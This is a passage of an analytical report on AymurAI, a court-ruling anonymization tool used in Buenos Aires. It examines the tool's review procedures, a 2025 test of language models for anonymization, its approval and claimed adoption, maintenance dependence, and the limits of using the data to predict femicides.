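The guide normally rates gender-based violence as high in likelihood and serious in harm, which makes it high risk. The risk is still medium after staff remove enough detail to make identification a remote possibility. The guide calls for a careful review of each medium-risk case.

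How likely a person is to be identified depends on local knowledge, so the table can't show it. "A nurse aged 34" describes many people in a city of three million but may describe only one in a village. An employee in the provincial capital may not know that a crime was widely discussed in a small town.

Córdoba therefore requires two people to look at each ruling. One anonymizes it and uploads it to an internal platform called Nexo. A supervisor then reviews the anonymization independently and can reject the file, giving reasons. If the supervisor thinks someone is likely to be identified even without names, the court postpones publication or sends the ruling to the office that runs Jurisemia. Nexo records who did what, so the court can trace a mistake later. The AymurAI manual describes the work of only one employee, so a court that wants a second reader has to arrange for one itself.

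### Keeping rulings on the court's own machines

To anonymize a ruling, software needs the version with all the names in it. If an employee pastes that version into a commercial chatbot, the court has given the data to an outside company, even if the chatbot removes every name. The company may promise not to keep the text or train on it, but the court can't easily check that.

AymurAI avoids this when it runs offline on the court's own equipment. The developers distribute it as a Docker container, a package that holds the program and everything it needs to run. The README explains how to copy the package onto a closed network. A court can check that the tool works offline by disconnecting the machine and anonymizing a ruling.

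The city judiciary's central server gives a weaker guarantee, because a break-in there could affect many courts at once. The amount exposed would depend on whether the server keeps copies of the files, which neither manual covers. A court should ask about this and about who can read the files before using the server for sensitive cases.

Court 13, also in Buenos Aires, had earlier built a different anonymizer with the city judiciary's statistics office. *El uso de inteligencia artificial para la anonimización de datos sensibles* describes a free web tool that combines a BERT model with fixed text patterns and replaces direct identifiers with pseudonyms. Fabrizzi and Mitelli, who wrote the paper and both worked at the court, say that the site stores nothing from the documents and that even the company providing the hardware can't read them. If so, the documents are well protected, but another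 court would have to trust that description or have an expert inspect the server. The code also comes in a Docker container, so a court could install the tool on its own machines instead.

Local processing protects the ruling only until the court publishes it. It doesn't prevent an employee from overlooking a name or uploading the original file by mistake.

### A 2025 experiment with language models

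*Anonimización de Documentos Legales usando LLMs con Preentrenamiento Continuo y Sintonizado Fino* (Ortman, Canteros and colleagues, 2025) tested two open language models small enough for a court to run offline, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). The researchers first trained the models further on about 21,000 Spanish-language legal documents, mixed with general text so that the models wouldn't lose their other abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on 150 short passages paired with correct anonymized versions, and tested them on 50 more passages containing 120 items to hide.

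Qwen did best, finding 92.79% of the items. However, the researchers excluded answers that weren't in the required format and didn't count the items in them as missed. The last column below roughly estimates the result if those items counted as missed, assuming the excluded answers were otherwise typical.

| Model | Answers in the right format | Items found in those answers | Items found overall (estimate) |
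|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fine-tuned only | 100% | 78.71% | 79% |
| LLaMA, with legal training first | 88.33% | 91.58% | 81% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned only | 88.33% | 88.06% | 78% |
| Qwen, with legal training first | 92.5% | 92.79% | 86% |

On this estimate, the legal training helped Qwen but made little difference to LLaMA, which found more items but produced more unusable answers. An unusable answer is less dangerous for a court than a missed name, because the employee can see the error and run the passage again.

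The scoring was also lenient. Ortman and colleagues accepted near matches so that a model would not lose credit for marking "Dr. Juan" instead of "Juan". But the usual form of their measure compares the shorter text with the best-matching part of the longer one, so it would also accept "Juan" for "Juan Pérez", which leaves the surname showing. With only 120 items, Qwen's true rate on such passages could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 96%.

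These results don't show whether Qwen is better or worse than AymurAI, because the researchers did not test AymurAI. They also used short passages from a legal publisher's collection, while AymurAI's model was trained on the rulings of one criminal court. The items to be anonymized included companies as well as people, addresses and identity numbers. Both language models date from 2024, so newer ones of the same size would probably do better.

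The language models wrote a new version of each passage and listed what they had hidden. A model that rewrites a whole ruling could change a date or drop a "not", and the test would not have caught such errors because it measured only whether the model found the right items. A court could avoid such errors by taking only the list from the model and using ordinary software to replace those items in the original.

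## From one court to others, and the limits of the tool

### The pilot at Court 10

Nobody seems to have published the date when Court 10 began using AymurAI. The court had probably started by 19 July 2023, when the A+ Alliance called the tool its research network's first pilot. On its GitHub page, DataGénero still calls AymurAI a prototype that only Court 10 uses, but that text dates from July 2024 or earlier.

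*Argentina*, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, gives the most detailed account of daily use, in the form of an example scenario. A court employee called Yasmín opens AymurAI in the morning and selects the folder of rulings that the judge signed the day before. For each ruling in turn, the software proposes labels for the personal data, and she accepts or rejects each label and adds any that the software missed. Because the scenario is only an example, it is better evidence of how the designers wanted staff to work than of what staff did. In the council's manual, the employee loads a single file instead of a folder.

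The only published figure for time saved may be for a different tool. At a congress on public rulings, whose proceedings Mexico's Supreme Court published (SCJN, 2025), Casas said an AI algorithm had cut the time needed to prepare a public version from ten minutes to three. He didn't name the software, but he mentioned a screen showing how much the algorithm had got right by itself, and said staff had removed personal data from the rulings before they were used for training. AymurAI's manual shows no such screen, and its developers keep their training rulings private because of their contents. Casas may well have meant IA², the court's earlier anonymizer.

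If AymurAI saved the same seven minutes, a court that publishes 600 rulings a year would gain 70 hours, or about two working weeks. But many rulings are longer than the 750 words someone can read in three minutes at 250 words a minute, so part of the saving probably came from checking only the highlighted words. At the same congress, María Amparo Hernández of Mexico's federal judiciary had the opposite worry, expecting faster AI redaction to become indiscriminate. She wanted officials to go back to deciding case by case.

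Neither the court nor DataGénero seems to have published an evaluation of the pilot's results or the number of rulings staff processed. Other Argentine legal tools have before-and-after figures. For example, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that PROMETEA, which drafts routine documents for the Buenos Aires prosecutor's office, cut the time to resolve cases requiring trial from 167 days to 38. Other offices can check a figure like that, although it doesn't measure the quality of the decisions.

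### What another court needs

Anyone can use and change AymurAI's code for free under its MIT licence, but the code comes without a warranty, so a court that publishes a victim's name by mistake can't expect to hold DataGénero liable.

One Docker command installs AymurAI and starts it on a computer that can then serve the other machines in the office. The command fetches whichever version the developers currently mark as "prod", so two courts that install AymurAI a year apart could get different models. A court should record which version it has and keep the file, or it may be unable to explain why the same ruling gets different labels at different times.

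Staff time is harder to provide than a server. DataGénero runs regular training sessions, but each court has to write its own procedure. Feldfeber told the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice that official guidelines may require anonymization but "don't specify how to accomplish this responsibly and safely". She asked for operating procedures with concrete examples.

The court also has to test the models itself. Outsiders can read the code and run the models, but without the private training rulings they can't rebuild them from the same data or check the published scores. A local test is easy to run, but a small one can miss errors. Suppose staff read 100 rulings that colleagues have anonymized with AymurAI in full and find no name left. If 3% of all such rulings had a name showing, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result therefore rules out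 error rates much above 3%, but a court that publishes 600 rulings a year could still expose someone in as many as 18 of them.

### Approval in Buenos Aires

The city judiciary has a committee that sets standards for AI in its courts. When members proposed asking every court about its experience with digital tools, they singled out the anonymizer that Casas used, according to the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA's *Acta de la reunión del 20 de agosto de 2025* (2025). Casas presented AymurAI to the committee on 24 September.

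The committee officially approved the tool at that meeting after a technical evaluation, according to the manual from the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA. The Consejo's minutes, *Acta de la reunión del 24 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), cover Casas's presentation but contain no vote, conditions or test results. There is little reason to doubt the approval, since minutes often leave things out and the manual refers to the body that approved AymurAI as "this Committee". It is much less clear what the evaluators tested. They could have checked that the program was secure and ran on the judiciary's machines without counting the names it missed.

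In July 2026 two judges from outside the city presented the committee with AVERAGE and JPG+, which analyse court documents with a gender perspective. The committee agreed that the judiciary's IT department would evaluate both before proposing them for approval, according to the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA's *Acta de la reunión del 14 de julio de 2026* (2026). At the same meeting it approved drafting a standard format for proposals. A judge in the city who is considering AymurAI could reasonably ask the IT department for its evaluation.

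The Consejo de la Magistratura de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires had AymurAI on a shared server by the end of September 2025, since its manual from that month gives the address. City courts could now use the tool without installing the models themselves, but it is unknown how many did. At the July 2026 meeting, an official proposed a survey of how much the criminal courts use the AI tools available to them, and the committee backed it, so the council still lacked precise figures ten months after the approval.

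Officials at the September meeting were mostly interested in anonymization. The representative of the city's highest court asked about the anonymizer, and the president of the criminal appeals chamber wanted anonymization for juvenile cases. According to the minutes, only Casas brought up the data on gender-based violence. Because AymurAI's two functions work separately, a court can anonymize rulings without ever adding data to a dataset.

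### Use and planned use elsewhere

Casas told the committee that other institutions were already using AymurAI. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists different institutions in an entry last modified on 29 May 2026. According to the entry, they are "currently" implementing the tool, which could mean anything from holding a first meeting to using it daily.

| Body | Casas, September 2025 | Directory, May 2026 | Other evidence |
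|---|---|---|---|
| Chubut judiciary | In use | Being implemented | No public statement of its own found |
| Misiones | In use in the judiciary | Being implemented at the federal court in Oberá | No public statement from the Oberá court found |
| Ministerio Público Tutelar, Buenos Aires | In use | Possibly the "Public Prosecutor's Office" | Its representative did not mention AymurAI |
| Entre Ríos judiciary | In use | Not listed | None |
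| Chile | In use, institution not named | Not listed | None |
| Córdoba judiciary | Not mentioned | Being implemented | Tested it; still anonymizing by hand in May 2026 |
| Attorney General's Office, Costa Rica | Not mentioned | Being implemented | KTH named the country in May 2025 |

Only Chubut clearly appears on both lists. Oberá is in Misiones, so the two entries for that province may refer to the same user, but a single federal court is much smaller than a provincial judiciary. The Ministerio Público Tutelar represents children and other people who need legal protection. Its delegate, Raúl Alfonsín, spoke at the same meeting as Casas and said that his office had been trying to automate some of its work but had made little progress for lack of money. He may have been referring to other projects, or the office may have been using AymurAI only on a small scale.

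The best check on the directory is Córdoba, where staff were still anonymizing by hand when the Poder Judicial adopted its guide, two weeks before the entry's last update. "Being implemented" therefore included a judiciary that was not yet using the tool for its routine work.

The highest count comes from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, which puts AymurAI in seven of Argentina's 23 provinces but does not name them. The two lists together contain four provinces (Chubut, Córdoba, Entre Ríos and Misiones), not counting the City of Buenos Aires, which is not a province. The institute may know of three more, or someone may have counted trials and training sessions as use. Outside Court 10, the public evidence points to interest and some testing, and perhaps regular use in a few places.

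Argentina's federal courts mostly deal with crimes such as drug trafficking and smuggling, and the Costa Rican body is not a court, so both would have more use for the anonymizer than for the dataset. The directory lists the tool as "Aymurai: anonymizer".

### Free software and who maintains it

At the September meeting Juan Corvalán, who represented the city's public prosecutors, argued that being free matters less for a system than being sustainable and gaining new functions over time. Corvalán had just shown the committee Privacy AI Studio, a platform he was developing, so he had a stake in the argument. He may not have been talking about AymurAI, although Casas had praised it as free at the start of the meeting.

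His point is good, whoever he had in mind. If DataGénero closed, courts could keep using their installed copies of AymurAI and, because the code is open, hire any competent programmer to repair them. A court that rents a closed platform can lose it when the supplier raises the price or goes out of business.

Making the code open doesn't fund its maintenance, however. DataGénero's GitHub page names two developers, both at collective.ai. The council runs the server, but its 2025 and 2026 manuals list DataGénero's email address and a WhatsApp number for users who have a problem. So a small non-profit that built the tool on grants provides user support for a city's judiciary. The council may have a support contract with DataGénero, but the manuals don't mention one.

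Retraining is a bigger problem than repairs. When legislators create a new offence or judges change how they write, someone has to label new rulings and train the model again. DataGénero and Court 10 can add these rulings to the original 1,200, but another court would have to adapt the finished model using its own labelled rulings. In practice, that court depends on the original team more than one would expect from the licence. Feldfeber warned Vergara about this kind of dependence. A court could reduce it by paying for maintenance or by having the judiciary's programmers learn to retrain the models.

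In December 2025 Casas showed the committee another tool, an AI agent that works with the database of all his court's decisions. Members considered ways to pay for the licences that other courts would need, according to the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA's *Acta de la reunión del 10 de diciembre de 2025* (2025). A fraction of what those licences cost might keep AymurAI up to date.

### One court's language, and other people's cooperation

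DataGénero warns on its GitHub page that AymurAI may not work well in countries with other legal systems or cultural norms, because its model was trained on rulings from one Argentine criminal court. When collecting data, it could miss offences and decisions that go by other names. When anonymizing rulings, it could leave identifying details in the text. For example, Argentine rulings identify people by a DNI number such as 20.111.222, while Chilean ones use a RUT, which ends in a hyphen and a check digit, as in 12.345.678-5. A model trained only on rulings with DNI numbers might fail to remove a RUT.

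One court's rulings come from a few people who probably reuse their own phrases, so the model could do worse even on rulings from a nearby court. The published scores can't show whether it does, because the model card mentions no rulings from other courts.

DataGénero also names the quality, consistency and availability of data as limits. If one judge always notes whether a couple has children and another never does, their datasets will differ because of their writing habits. *Gobernar la inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026), by the Argentine policy institute CIPPEC, describes this as a weakness of the country's whole justice system, where data follow few common standards. It adds that courts often adopt AI faster than they develop the capacity to supervise and evaluate it.

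The last limit that DataGénero lists is the cooperation of court officials, along with the wider political and cultural setting, since software can't make a reluctant judge publish rulings. At the Mexican congress, Samahanta Paredón of Equis Justicia para las Mujeres said that when people asked courts for rulings about groups that have suffered discrimination, the courts replied that they kept no record of them, because the details were sensitive personal data that they weren't allowed to collect. AymurAI could have made those records easier to produce, but officials would still have had to accept that they were allowed to keep them.

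If only willing courts take part, their combined rulings would not represent the whole country, because judges who publish everything may handle gender-based violence differently from those who publish nothing.

### Could the data help prevent femicides?

Like the A+ Alliance, Vergara hopes the data will one day help prevent feminicides by identifying women in mortal danger before the violence happens, but Feldfeber's claims are more modest.

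To find what comes before a killing, researchers would need to know which complainants were later killed. Court 10's dataset covers a case through its appeals, but it has no column for what happened to the woman afterwards. Outsiders can't easily find out because the court has removed her name. Someone with access to the case files on both complaints and killings could link them, under strict safeguards, but that would be a different project from publishing open data.

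The numbers are also small for machine learning. The Supreme Court counted 247 femicides in Argentina in 2024, according to El Cronista's *Ni Una Menos* (2025). The City of Buenos Aires has about 7% of the country's population, so its proportional share would be about 17 a year across all its courts, and some of those women would never have had a case. *Difficulties and challenges for femicide research in Latin America* (Gambetta, 2022) notes that researchers define femicide in several ways and struggle with poor sources and limited access to information. Pooling figures from different countries would therefore first require agreement on what to count.

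Even a good model would mostly raise false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 complainants are later killed, a model that flags 8 of those 10 but also 5% of the other women would raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than 2 in 100 of its warnings would be right. Such warnings might be good enough for deciding whom a social worker should call first, but they would be a poor reason to lock anyone up.

The data also leaves out women who didn't report the violence or whose complaints ended before a judge wrote a ruling. If the most dangerous men are also the best at keeping their partners from going to the police, the dataset will contain too few of the cases that matter most. Court orders also distort the data. When a judge recognises the danger and keeps a man away, that may save the woman's life, and a model could learn that the warning signs in her case were harmless.

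Quiroga told the Mexican congress that Court 10 had added to its dataset the categories that the Supreme Court's Domestic Violence Office uses for complaints. Her court hoped that people could one day follow a case from the complaint to the judge's decision. For example, if the Office recorded threats with a weapon in a fifth of its complaints and the courts in only a twentieth of their rulings, someone should investigate the difference. That comparison would require the other courts that receive the Office's cases to keep the dataset too, but so far they seem more interested in the anonymizer.
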